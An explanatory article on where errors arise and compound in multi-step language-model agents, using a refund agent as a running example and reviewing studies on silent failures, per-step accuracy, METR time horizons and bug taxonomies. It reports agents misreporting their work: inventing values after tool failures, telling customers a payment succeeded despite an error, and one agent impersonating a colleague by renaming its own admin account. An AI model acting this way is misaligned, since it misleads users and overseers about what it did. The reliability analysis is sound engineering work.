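# Where risk concentrates in multi-step software agents

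## The parts of an agent pipeline and what counts as an error in it

A software agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, ordinary code carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again, until it declares the task done. Companies use agents to answer customers, repair code, search databases and operate other software. A task can take dozens of steps, and a mistake in any of them can end up in the result. Anyone assessing an agent therefore wants to know where mistakes begin, how they affect later steps and which ones go unnoticed. Counting the failures at each stage can mislead them about which stage to repair first, because a rare failure that nobody notices, such as sending money to the wrong place, may do more harm than frequent failures that are easy to spot.

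### One refund, step by step

For example, an online shop might use an agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that the kettle she ordered in March leaks and asks for her money back. She has bought two kettles, one in March for $40 (order 5512) and one in May for $65 (order 5890). The agent has to read the request, look up the order, check the refund policy, issue the refund, update the customer's record and tell her what it has done.

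OpenAI's *Running agents*, a guide to the company's toolkit for building agents, describes the loop behind such a run. The program calls the model and inspects its output. If the output contains a tool call (a structured request to run a function, a command or an outside service), the program runs it and repeats the loop. If the model has handed the task to a more specialised agent, the program switches to that agent and repeats the loop. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer with no further tool calls. Each pass through the loop is one step, made up of a model output, the action it causes and the result that comes back.

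In the refund run, the model might first output a call to a search function, with the customer's number, the word "kettle" and a month. The shop's order service runs the search and returns an order as structured data. The program adds that data to the context, the text the model receives at each step, which contains its instructions, the customer's message and the tool results so far. The model then generates a call to fetch the refund policy, later a call to issue the refund, and finally the message to the customer.

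A trace is the recorded sequence of an agent's steps. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the final state of the outside world. A flight-booking agent may end its trace by saying the flight is booked, but the outcome depends on whether the airline's database holds a reservation. Anthropic's sketch of a test for a refund agent checks both. It searches the trace for calls that verify the customer's identity, process a refund of at most $100 and send a confirmation, and it searches the shop's data for a refund with the status "processed".

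### Four stages where software meets model output

An agent connects a language model, which produces likely text, to ordinary software, which requires exact values. The two meet in four places: tool calls, state handling, exception handling and output validation. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) sorts bugs from open-source agent projects in a similar way. It describes symptoms in tool calls, the interpretation of structured output, runtime execution and exception handling, and lists state management among the root causes.

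An agent acts through tool calls. In a conventional refund program, a developer writes and tests the call to the payment service once, but an agent's model writes a new call in every run. It chooses the function, names the parameters and fills in the values, and it can get any one of these wrong even when the others are right.

State is everything that later steps depend on: the context, any stored memory, the records of the runtime (the code that runs the loop, also called the harness) and the outside systems that the agent changes. Some of it survives only because the model keeps copying it. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting agents to tools, has no session that links one call to the next. A service that keeps a shopping basket therefore returns an identifier, which the model has to include in each later call, as it does with an order number. *Dependable Long-Horizon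 LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a conventional integrity check can establish only that nobody has altered or damaged a stored value. An agent also needs to know that the value came from a sound source and refers to the thing the task is about. For example, order number 5890 would pass the check if the model copied it correctly at every step, even if it were the wrong order.

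Exception handling covers what happens when a call does not work: the payment service is down, say, or the order number does not exist.

Output validation covers the checks on what a tool returns, what the model produces and what the run finally delivers. A schema check tests whether data has the required form. A postcondition check tests whether the outside world is as intended after an action. *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors* (fredericbarthelet, 2025), an accepted proposal for changing the protocol, gives an example of data that has the right form but is still wrong. A flight-booking tool requires a future departure date in the form day/month/year. The tool's published schema can express the pattern of digits but not the requirement that the date be in the future, so last year's date passes. A $65 refund on order 5890 would also pass a schema check.

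### Fault, error and failure

Engineers of dependable systems distinguish between failures, errors and faults. The usual definitions come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. A failure is an event in which the service a user receives deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or supposed cause of an error.

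The kettle run can contain a fault, an error and a failure. Suppose the model labels its month filter "order_month" where the order service expects "month". The service ignores the unknown filter instead of rejecting it, and returns the customer's most recent kettle order, number 5890. The fault is the misnamed filter, together with a service design that lets it through. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) documents public research services that behave this way. The error is the wrong order number, which is now in the context. The failure occurs when the shop pays $65 for a kettle that works and the customer reads that her leaking one is settled.

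Between the search and the payment, nothing had yet gone wrong from the customer's point of view. The order data included a purchase date in May. If the model had compared that date with her message, a second search would have replaced the wrong number, and she would have received the right refund a moment later. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never reach a system's output, since the system may overwrite the bad value or never need it.

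Whether a problem is called a fault or a failure also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system, because a component's failure becomes a fault for whatever relies on it. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) applies this to tool calls, treating a tool server's failure as an external fault for the agent. The team behind the order service can therefore correctly call a wrong result a failure, while the team behind the agent correctly calls the same result a fault.

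A malformed call that the agent notices and repairs is an error but not a failure. Wang and colleagues observe that an unauthorised disclosure of customer data is a safety failure even if the final answer is correct.

### Loud and silent failures

If the order service had rejected the unknown filter, the agent would have received an error message, which is a loud failure. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) counts timeouts, missing tools and unknown-argument errors as loud because each gives the agent an explicit error. A quiet fault returns a value of the right type and shape but with the wrong content. Crashes are also loud, as is the exception that the toolkit raises when a run exceeds its turn limit, which the Python version of OpenAI's *Running agents* describes.

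*Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) defines a silent failure between an agent and a tool by three conditions: the call appears to succeed; the information returned is incomplete, altered, ambiguous or otherwise insufficient for the task; and nothing adequately discloses this to the agent or user downstream. The kettle search meets all three. *RITE* (2026), a test of shopping agents, includes a stranger case in which a profile tool that used to return "local sports" as a customer's interest returns "blockchain" after an update. Both are valid labels, so the tool signals no failure.

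Older writing uses these terms differently. Avižienis and colleagues use "silent failure" for a failure in which the system delivers nothing, and call a failure without a warning "unsignaled". A tool that hangs forever is silent in their sense. In an agent, the hang becomes a loud failure only if the runtime has a time limit, which is one reason the protocol recommends timeouts on tool calls.

The useful test for judging risk is whether a person receives a signal they can act on. The payment service can return a clear timeout, and the agent can still tell the customer that her money is on its way. The failure is then silent for the customer and the shop, even though the program received an error. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) argues that an honest report that data is unavailable leaves someone downstream able to recover, while an invented value does not.

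### A model reads the error message

In a conventional program, a rejected call typically raises an exception, which interrupts the normal flow and passes control to code that a programmer wrote to handle it. If no such code exists, the program stops. A programmer can work out beforehand what will happen. In an agent, the error message usually becomes more text in the context, and the next step depends on what the model generates after it.

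Designers want the model to see errors so that it can correct them. In the flight-booking example, the model requests a date that has already passed. Under the old handling, the server returned "Invalid params" and the application intercepted the message, so the model had no explanation and sent another past date. Under the handling that fredericbarthelet proposed, the model receives today's date and a message that dates must be in the future, and it moves the booking forward by a year. The Model Context Protocol now recommends passing such errors to the model. But the correction is a guess, which is good if the traveller gave only a day and a month but bad if she mistyped something else.

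The same freedom allows worse guesses. If the policy lookup fails in the refund run, the model may assume a 30-day return window because many shops have one. When a tool fails, an agent must either report the failure or assert a value it does not have, and according to *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), the prompts that companies deploy do not specify which. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, uses the term "fail-plausible" for cases where the model turns the error into fluent content for the user. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *SHIELDA* that try-catch blocks, the standard construct for handling exceptions, cannot probe an agent's decision-making. These blocks react only when code raises an exception, which a poor inference does not do.

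Even a simple retry works differently in an agent. Payment services often prevent double payment with an idempotency key, a label that identifies repeated requests. Conventional code retries by sending the same request with the same key, but an agent's model generates the request again and may word the reason field differently. A key derived from the request's contents may then no longer match the original. In that case, if the first payment went through and only the reply was lost, the shop pays twice. Resetting the agent to an earlier point does not reverse the payment, because it was made in a system the agent does not control.

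### Errors that start in the plan

Some errors begin before the agent uses any interface. Zhou and colleagues treat reasoning and planning as a separate phase with its own exceptions, including ambiguous and conflicting goals. In one of their examples, a user tells a music tutoring agent that "this is too slow", which could refer to the playback, the pace of the lessons or the timing of a segment. In another, a user asks for a ticket that is both cheap and fast without indicating which matters more. The shop's customer could also have written "please sort this out" and meant a replacement. An agent that refunded her would have done the wrong task, even though its calls were valid and in a sensible order.

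Wang and colleagues describe a more extreme example from a real trace. In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent a different colleague a question addressed to Alex, and for the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the agent's decision to rename an account instead of searching the directory, and they say that no single step is a familiar model error. A log of rejected calls would be little help in finding such a mistake.

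Planning and task understanding belong in any assessment, although they are not interfaces and no schema covers them. Otherwise, evaluators will attribute errors in planning and understanding to whichever stage makes them visible. For example, a wrong refund looks like a payment problem even when the agent misread the request.

### What makes a stage risky

The risk of a stage depends on four quantities: how often it errs, how far the error spreads, how likely someone or something is to catch it in time, and how much harm it does if nobody catches it. Multiplying these, with some care, gives an expected loss. The classical vocabulary already has terms for them. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish detected errors from latent ones, describe how errors propagate between components, and grade failures from minor to catastrophic. The harm from a minor failure is similar in size to the benefit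 of correct service, while the harm from a catastrophic one is orders of magnitude larger. They call a system dependable if it avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable.

Errors tend to spread further when they are harder to detect. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), a test of agents that plan across large collections of tools, agents never passed an explicit error message as an argument to a later call, although some kept looking for follow-up tools as if the failed call had worked. When a call failed silently, they used the invalid value as evidence for later calls.

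Suppose the shop's order search rejects one call in ten because the model has written a date in the wrong format. The service returns an error message, the model corrects the date, and the customer waits an extra second. Suppose also that in one run in a thousand, the wrong order number enters the context. The policy check passes because the May purchase falls within the return window. The shop then refunds $25 too much, records the refund against a working kettle, and sends a confirmation that looks normal. Because order 5512 still has no refund against it, the shop may also pay for the leaking kettle. A count of failures would include a hundred date errors for every wrong order number, but the shop would benefit more from checking the purchase date against the customer's message before paying than from eliminating every date-format error.

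## Estimating how errors add up over many steps

The refund agent must get six steps right, from reading the request to writing to the customer. Suppose it gets each step right 98% of the time, and a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. It then gets all six right in about 89% of its runs (0.98^6). An agent that repairs software may need 50 steps, and at the same accuracy only about 36% of its runs contain no mistakes (0.98^50). By the product rule, a run of n independent steps, each right with probability p, contains no mistakes with probability p^n.

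In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearranged the rule to show that a task can run for ln(s)/ln(p) steps before its success rate falls to s, where p is the probability that each step succeeds.

| Accuracy per step | Clean runs of 6 steps | Clean runs of 50 steps | Length at which half the runs are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 74% | 8% | 14 steps |
| 98% | 89% | 36% | 34 steps |
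| 99% | 94% | 61% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 693 steps |

Correcting errors helps as much as avoiding them. If the agent notices and corrects half of its errors, a 2% error rate per step falls to an uncorrected rate of 1%, and the share of 50-step runs that finish with no uncorrected errors rises from 0.36 to 0.99^50 = 0.61.

### What the rule assumes

Sinha and colleagues state that the formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, that steps are independent, and that any single error fails the task. They use the formula as an illustration, and their own experiments contradict it.

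Some steps are harder than others. Suppose the refund agent gets five of its steps right 99.5% of the time but finds the right order only 90% of the time. It then completes 88% of runs without an error, about the same as if every step were 98% accurate. Raising the order search to 99% would increase that to 97%, while perfecting the other five steps would increase it only to 90%. The average accuracy per step can therefore be good enough to estimate how often whole runs succeed, but it doesn't show which step to fix.

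Whether errors are independent matters even more over long runs. Suppose an agent errs in 2% of its steps overall, but only because one run in ten has a confusing customer request, and in those runs it errs at every fifth step. The product rule predicts that 36% of 50-step runs will be clean, but nine in ten are, whatever their length. The rule is too pessimistic here because the errors cluster in a few difficult runs. It is too optimistic when errors cause further errors.

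### Failure rates over long tasks

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), it reports each model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, explains the results with a version of the product rule in which every minute of human work carries the same risk of failure, known as a constant hazard rate. Success then falls exponentially with task length, so the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success.

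If the hazard is constant, the task length a model completes 80% of the time should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 of the length it completes half the time. The ratios in METR's data are lower. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in the original data, the lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 on its original task suite were further from the prediction, at 27 minutes and 4 hours 49 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. With a constant hazard, its 80% horizon would have been 93 minutes.

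The newer version of METR's suite, which has 228 tasks, shows the same pattern. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, fitted success curves to the suite's run-by-run data. For 19 of the 20 models with enough data, the slope of the curve implies a ratio of a quarter or less.

A constant hazard on each task can still produce such results if some tasks are riskier per minute than others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 20 minutes on half the tasks in a suite and 8 hours on the other half. Its success rate across the whole suite falls to 80% at about 14 minutes and to 50% at about 68 minutes, a ratio of 0.20, compared with 0.32 for each group on its own. The riskier tasks cause nearly all the early failures. At greater lengths the agent fails almost all of them, so the remaining successes come from the safer tasks and the curve flattens.

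Ord described this effect in a footnote. According to Zhao, he nevertheless concluded in February 2026 that agents' hazard, or failure rate, is probably not constant and that it declines as a task goes on. Zhao shows that the success curve cannot establish this. In a model where tasks vary in difficulty, the same curve may fit a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task, depending on how difficulty varies.

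Running each task more than once gives better evidence of whether the hazard is constant. If it is, two runs of a 30-minute task carry the same total risk as one run of an equally difficult 60-minute task. Both runs should therefore succeed about as often as a single run of an hour-long task, however much tasks vary in difficulty. If the hazard fell during a task, both short runs would succeed less often than the single long run, because the agent would go through the risky opening twice.

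Zhao found no model for which the data clearly indicated a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in METR's original suite, the pairs did better than a constant hazard allows, which suggests a rising one. In the newer suite, this result holds for nine of ten leading models in the main analysis, but for none when Zhao keeps only tasks whose human times come from people attempting them. Two things could explain the result where it holds. Agents may fail more often as they get further into a task, or longer tasks may become harder for agents faster than they do for people. METR's data can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because nobody has run the same task at several lengths.

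A 50% horizon is a poor guide to what an agent can do reliably. If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, the task length an agent could complete 99% of the time would be about a seventieth of its horizon, and the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 suggest the true length is even shorter. METR considers its own data too limited to measure horizons at success rates as high as 95%. A company that needs its refund agent to be right 99 times in 100 will have to test it by running its own tasks many times.

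### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy stays constant during a run, using a very simple task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a number to each of a set of common five-letter words. At every turn it receives one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models were close to perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in this test, with 32 billion parameters, had made a mistake in more than half its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on, even though the scoring did not penalise a turn for starting from a wrong total.

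Models may make more errors in later steps because they handle long contexts badly, or because seeing their own mistakes in the context tends to lead them to make more, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. To separate the two causes, they rewrote the models' histories to contain either a hundred turns of correct answers or a chosen share of wrong ones. With a correct history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were still nearly perfect at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, even in larger models. A plausible explanation is that language models learn to continue text in keeping with what came before, so a history full of errors makes another error more likely.

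The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. The history also left out their reasoning from earlier turns, so the experiment does not show whether the training or the shorter history kept their accuracy stable. Dropping old turns from the context helped models that do not reason, but telling them to recheck their previous answer helped only partly, because the rechecking used up context.

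Many current agents run on reasoning models, so the problem may be smaller for them than the original finding suggests. The evidence from real agent tasks is also weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. They counted an agent stuck in a loop of similar searches as an example, but such an agent may be looping only because it has not found a better approach.

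*Pigeonholing* (2026) gave seven open models difficult multiple-choice science questions, with wrong answers already in the conversation. When the models answered incorrectly, they repeated one of those wrong answers more than 75% of the time. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that agents built on small models tend to repeat a call that has just failed, and notes that clearing the failure from the context also removes the information about what went wrong.

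An error can also persist without making any new error more likely. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B keep a ledger for 400 steps with reasoning switched off. At each step the model added two numbers, increased a counter by one and reported whether it had seen the record's code before. It made no counter errors over 8,000 steps in total. Serval then changed one counter value in the history by 10, and in all 20 runs the model kept counting from the wrong number. When a message before each later step gave the correct value, the model returned to the correct count within two steps in all 20 runs. The refund agent's wrong order number could persist in the same way.

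Serval's other results show why a single accuracy per step can mislead. Errors in recognising repeated codes rose from 0.2% of steps in the first half of the run to 1.1% in the second, partly because later records repeated codes from much further back. Accuracy on the sums showed no clear change. The counter made no errors without added text, but it failed in every run when a block of irrelevant text was inserted before each step. It also failed in every run when the inserted text was a list of the codes seen so far, which the model could have used to spot duplicates.

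Even if past errors cause harm by being in the context, removing them can make results worse when they have already changed an outside system. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They froze runs in which an agent had stored a wrong value in an outside system, edited the history, and let another model continue. The model got 66% of the remaining items right when they added a note that named the mistake and gave the correct value, compared with 51% when the note was neutral. Rewriting the history so that the agent appeared to have stored the correct value lowered the share from 50% to 44%, because the wrong value was still in the system. The models were GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, so newer models can still be misled by a false history. If the refund agent pays for the wrong kettle, deleting the payment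 from its context would also delete its record of what needs reversing.

### Early errors that later stages repair

The product rule assumes that a run fails if its first step is wrong. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, measured how often this happens in a chain of three models. A planner answers a multiple-choice question, an executor answers it again after seeing the planner's answer, and a critic reviews the result. Barrak tried eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on programming, logic and general exam questions. The planner's error rate ranged from 0.8%, for Gemini on programming, to 40.5%, for GPT-4o on the exam questions. Barrak concludes that this error rate is the strongest predictor of whether the pipeline fails.

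This conclusion follows partly from the scoring rule. If the planner is wrong and the answer goes uncorrected, the rule attributes the failure to the planner, even though the executor and critic both had the question and could have answered it themselves. In open-ended work, deciding which early error caused a failure is even harder, and an early failure may prevent later steps from being attempted.

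In Barrak's counts for the exam questions, the share of planner errors that later stages repaired differed sharply between planners. GPT-4o as planner gave 213 wrong first answers in 526 cases, but its pipelines ended with only 84 wrong answers. The later stages repaired most of the errors, particularly when they used stronger models. Gemini as planner made far fewer errors, with 58 wrong first answers in 789 cases, but its pipelines ended with 57, so the later stages removed almost none on balance. One likely reason is that questions too hard for Gemini, the strongest model, are also too hard for the models checking it. Multiplying the planner's error rate by a fixed repair rate would therefore give badly wrong estimates for both sets of pipelines.

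The later stages changed a correct answer to a wrong one in at most 1.9% of cases. However, these were multiple-choice questions, which a second model can answer from scratch. The executor in a refund pipeline can't correct a misunderstanding as easily if it receives only an order number and an instruction to pay.

### Errors that become harder to detect

An early error is also easier to catch before later steps build on it. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) studied a chain of four agents that writes financial reports. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns them into prose, and a reviewer checks that the report is consistent. Each agent sees only the previous agent's text. In one example, the researcher gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst calculates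 an increase of 8.3%, the writer attributes it to supply-chain disruption, and the reviewer approves the analysis as sound.

Singh and Pawar planted 346 such errors in the researcher's output, changing amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. They had GPT-4o look for suspicious claims at each stage without access to the filings. It detected 72.0% of the errors in the researcher's output, 60.4% in the analyst's, 53.2% in the writer's and 50.9% in the reviewer's. Most of the decline came in the first two handoffs, as the analyst turned figures into calculations and the writer turned those into prose.

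Singh and Pawar describe the process with a four-state Markov model, in which an error's next state depends only on its current one. The error begins as a raw fact, becomes a derived figure, then part of a narrative, and finally "invisible". Automatic checks at the three handoffs compared numbers with reference values and missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of the errors. Multiplying these rates gives a 10.6% chance that an error escapes all three checks. In the actual runs, 16.2% of the errors survived to the final report, compared with 60.7% with no checks and 58.4% with only a check at the end. Singh and Pawar therefore recommend placing the first check right after the researcher, before anything is calculated from its figures. They also advise checking facts before an agent writes them to memory and wherever the outputs of parallel agents are combined.

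The advice is sensible, but these numbers are weaker evidence for it than they appear. The final check could flag errors but not correct them, so it had little chance of reducing the number that remained. A real pipeline could send a flagged report back for correction.

The model also wrongly assumes that the checks failed independently. If they had, at least one would have caught 89% of the errors. Together they caught 76.9%, only 1.5 points more than the first check alone. The 89.3% miss rate at the last handoff is also misleading, because it appears to count all 346 planted errors, including those already corrected. Only 24.6% of the errors were still in the writer's text at that point, and the last check flagged 10.7%, which would be more than two fifths of those remaining.

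Singh and Pawar conclude that the first check is worth more than the other two combined, but its separate value is unknown because no version of the pipeline had only that check. Even after the first check, 70.2% of the errors were still in the analyst's text, compared with 92.2% in the pipeline without checks. After the second check, 24.6% were still in the writer's text, compared with 65.9% without checks. The second check found few new errors, but it may have corrected many that the first had flagged and the analyst had repeated anyway.

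The study covers a linear pipeline in one field, where most important claims are numbers. The errors in the study were fairly large, and Singh and Pawar expect their checks to catch a smaller share of errors below 5%. They did not test handoffs that pass the original figures along as structured data, which might prevent much of the problem. The same reasoning supports checking the purchase date before the payment in the refund run, since the final confirmation may include the amount but not the date.

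### Does compounding explain a 25% success rate?

Compounding errors are an easy explanation for any agent that does badly, because long runs offer more chances to fail. *Less Is More* (Narasimhan, 2026) uses this explanation for an agent that answers questions about computer code with Joern, a code search program. The study compared three ways of using a language model on 20 tasks, each attempted three times. With Qwen 2.5 72B, having the model write a search query directly gave the correct result in 43.3% of runs. Having it fill in a structured form, which ordinary code turned into a query, gave the correct result in 58.3%. The agent, which called search tools in a loop, was correct in 25.0%.

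The agent took 4.8 steps on average, and Narasimhan calculates that even 90% accuracy per step would yield about 59% success, which he calls consistent with the observed gap. But 59% is more than twice the agent's actual success rate of 25%, and the 90% is an assumption, since the study did not score individual steps. With 4.8 steps, the product rule gives 25% success only if accuracy is about 75% per step. Differences in run length do not explain the lower success rate, because averaging the product rule over short and long runs gives a higher rate than applying it to the average length.

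Several other factors in the study could explain the agent's low score. All three methods failed on six of the 20 tasks, so 18 of the agent's 60 runs would probably have failed regardless of the number of steps. Leaving those tasks out raises its success rate to 36%. In 8 runs, the agent reached its limit of ten steps without giving an answer. The scoring was also stricter for the agent, which had to write out its result as text, while the other methods returned the output of a query directly. Accepting partial matches raised the agent's score from 25.0% to 35.0%.

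The agent's successes were also concentrated in a few tasks. It solved four tasks in all three attempts and failed 14 in all three. If every attempt had an independent 25% chance of success, the expected number of tasks solved all three times would be less than one. The model ran at temperature 0, which makes repeated attempts similar, so this does not prove that difficulty was the cause. Still, the failures do not look like random slips spread evenly over the steps.

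Compounding probably contributed to some of the failures Narasimhan describes, such as when a search returned too much loosely related code and led the agent to reason from the wrong material. In other failures, the agent got the correct result from a tool and then misreported it in its final answer, which could happen just as easily in a run with a single search. Compounding alone therefore does not explain the 25%. Estimating its share would require a score for each step, because some per-step accuracy will make the product rule fit any overall success rate.

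## Counting failures by stage, and why the counts disagree

An overall success rate does not show which stage of an agent needs repair, so researchers have sorted failures by stage. Their results differ widely, mostly because they counted different things. Tool invocation accounts for 3% of faults in one study, while tool failures appear in 95% of failed runs in another.

*Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (Zhang, Zhang and Tan, 2026) describes a bug in SmolAgents, a framework for building agents, that stopped a manager agent from passing tasks to its team. The model had to put the task in a named field, and the framework's built-in prompt gave the field's name as "request" when the correct name was "task". This is one prompt fault in a count of bug reports, but in a count of failed runs it could appear every time a manager agent tried to delegate, and an observer would probably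 file each case under tool calls.

### Bug reports

Shah and colleagues drew their 385 faults from 13,602 closed bug reports and accepted code changes in 40 popular open-source projects. Two of the researchers labelled the faults in batches of 25 and discussed unclear cases after each batch. Six of their 14 categories contain about three quarters of the faults.

| Category | Faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
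| Dependencies and environment | 72 | A framework will not install on Windows because a library it needs does not support Windows |
| Input interpretation | 59 | A function returns nothing where the calling code expects a group of values |
| Interaction with the model provider | 48 | A framework sends a setting that the provider's software no longer accepts |
| Failure handling | 47 | A database deletion goes wrong and the program hides the error |
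| Agent lifecycle and state | 38 | An agent keeps running because its stopping rule is faulty |
| Tool invocation | 11 | An agent sends a tool wrongly structured arguments |

The 14 categories add up to 370 faults, not 385. The percentages for symptoms and root causes are based on smaller totals, 352 and 361, although the paper presents the symptom table as covering all 385 faults. The gaps are too small to change the overall pattern.

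Installation has the most faults in this table and tool invocation the fewest, but the category for tool invocation is narrow. It covers calls that break a tool's rules or reach a defective tool, while failed access to outside services (19 faults) and problems with files and databases (21) are counted separately. The broader group of faults involving tools and outside systems contains 62, or 17% of the total. Zhang and colleagues also assign 62 bugs, 15% of theirs, to the layer of a framework that runs tools and code. The two studies therefore report similar shares for tools when their categories are about equally broad.

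The most common root cause, with 101 faults, is that one component supplies data in a form that another does not expect. The supplier may be a language model, but in several of the paper's examples both components are ordinary code, so not all 101 faults are mistakes by a model.

The sample is also a poor guide to how agents fail once they are running. Frameworks accounted for 234 of the faults and finished applications for only 37. Build and installation errors make up 60 of the 352 labelled symptoms, and they occur before an agent takes its first step. A shop that has installed its refund agent and pinned its library versions will rarely see them.

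Shah and colleagues asked 145 practitioners how relevant each type of fault was to their work, and the ratings did not follow the counts. Faults involving tools and outside systems received the highest average rating, 4.04 out of 5, although they were the least common group. The most common group, infrastructure faults, received the lowest, 3.93. The difference in ratings is small, but it does not support the idea that the most common faults matter most.

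Zhang and colleagues examined 409 fixed bugs in five frameworks. Two of the researchers labelled each bug independently, and after the first round their agreement, corrected for chance, stayed above 0.89 (1 is perfect). The layer that connects a framework to language models had the most bugs (25%), followed by the layer that coordinates agents and workflows (20%). Familiar coding mistakes, such as a missing case or a wrong variable, caused 52% of the bugs, and faults specific to agents caused 22%.

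These percentages depend on the sampling. LangChain, one of the frameworks, supplied 419 of the 820 candidate bugs, so the researchers kept a random 100 of those to stop LangChain from dominating the sample. They say they wanted to identify the kinds of bug that occur, not how common each is. They also excluded mistakes in the applications that people build with the frameworks, and failures caused by the model's behaviour. The study would therefore not count a refund agent that misreads a request while all its code works as intended.

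A third study, *When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon and colleagues, 2026), examines mistakes made by people building agents. The researchers collected 1,268 posts and pieces of code, mostly from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, and excluded projects run by the frameworks' own developers. Two doctoral students labelled the Stack Overflow and GitHub material. They traced 57% of the Stack Overflow bugs to the agent core rather than to the agent's tools, memory or planning component. They had only four components to choose from, so one was likely to receive a large share. The data are also fairly old for this field, since the number of posts peaked in 2023.

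### Which symptoms go with which causes

Shah and colleagues also looked for labels that often occur together. They treated each fault as a row listing its type, symptom and root cause, then used the Apriori algorithm to search the rows for rules of the form "faults with label X tend to have label Y".

Two numbers describe such a rule. Its support is the share of all faults that have both labels. Its confidence is the share of faults with label X that also have label Y:

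confidence(X → Y) = (faults with both X and Y) / (faults with X)

For example, 28 faults appeared as installation errors, and the root cause of 26 of them was a change in a library that the software depended on. The confidence is 26/28, or 93%, and the support is 26/385, or 7%. Problems with state management caused 12 of the 24 faults in which an agent behaved strangely, a confidence of 50%.

A rule's confidence needs to be compared with how common its second label is overall. State management caused 14% of all faults, so strange behaviour makes it about three and a half times as likely to be the cause, which is useful to someone debugging an agent. However, the researchers kept any rule with a confidence of at least 30%, and mismatched data formats caused 28% of all faults. A rule that pointed to mismatched formats with 30% confidence would be barely better than ignoring the symptom.

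A rule that links a fault to a symptom may also be weaker in reverse. Two thirds of the faults in exception handling (18 of 27) produced unhandled exceptions, but those 18 are only 40% of the 45 unhandled exceptions in the sample. A developer who sees an unhandled exception should therefore not assume that the exception handling is at fault.

Shah and colleagues say the rules show which labels occur together and do not establish causes, yet they also describe the rules as paths along which failures propagate. The data cannot show propagation, because a row doesn't record which event came first. The same two people also chose all three labels after reading the same report. If they decided that a fault lay in exception handling, they would be inclined to describe its symptom as an unhandled exception. Some of the associations may therefore reflect the meaning of the labels more than the behaviour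 of the software.

### Why crashes dominate bug reports

In Zhang and colleagues' study, 54% of bugs caused crashes or error messages, and another 11% caused failures to start. Islam and colleagues found that crashes were the effect of 61% of bugs on Stack Overflow and 47% of those on GitHub, but the effect was unknown for 7% of the Stack Overflow bugs and 27% of the GitHub bugs. Excluding the unknown cases nearly removes the difference, with crashes accounting for about 65% of the remaining Stack Overflow bugs and 64% of the remaining GitHub bugs.

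By contrast, failures in which an agent did not do its task and left no record of failing made up 1.6% of the Stack Overflow bugs and 5.6% of the GitHub bugs. Such failures may be undercounted. A crash stops the work and gives the developer a message to paste into a report. If the refund agent pays $65 instead of $40, someone must notice the wrong amount, suspect a bug, find a way to reproduce it and write it up. All three studies also favoured reports with a confirmed fix or enough detail to identify the problem, which are harder to produce for a quiet error.

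Developers on Stack Overflow reported about 38 crashes for every silent failure. If they are 38 times as likely to report a crash as a silent failure, the two are equally common in practice. Nobody has measured how much more likely they are to report a crash. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their data exclude silent and unreported failures.

Their sample does contain some quiet bugs that somebody happened to catch. In one, a user told LangChain to run a model on four GPUs, but the setting had no effect and the model ran entirely on the CPU. One practitioner told Shah and colleagues that many of the failures his or her team sees are outputs that look right but are logically wrong. The researchers accepted that their categories might need a clearer place for such failures.

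### Failed runs

Studies of failed runs start with a wrong result and look for what caused it. Benchmark tasks have known answers, so the scoring program can catch wrong results that no user would have reported.

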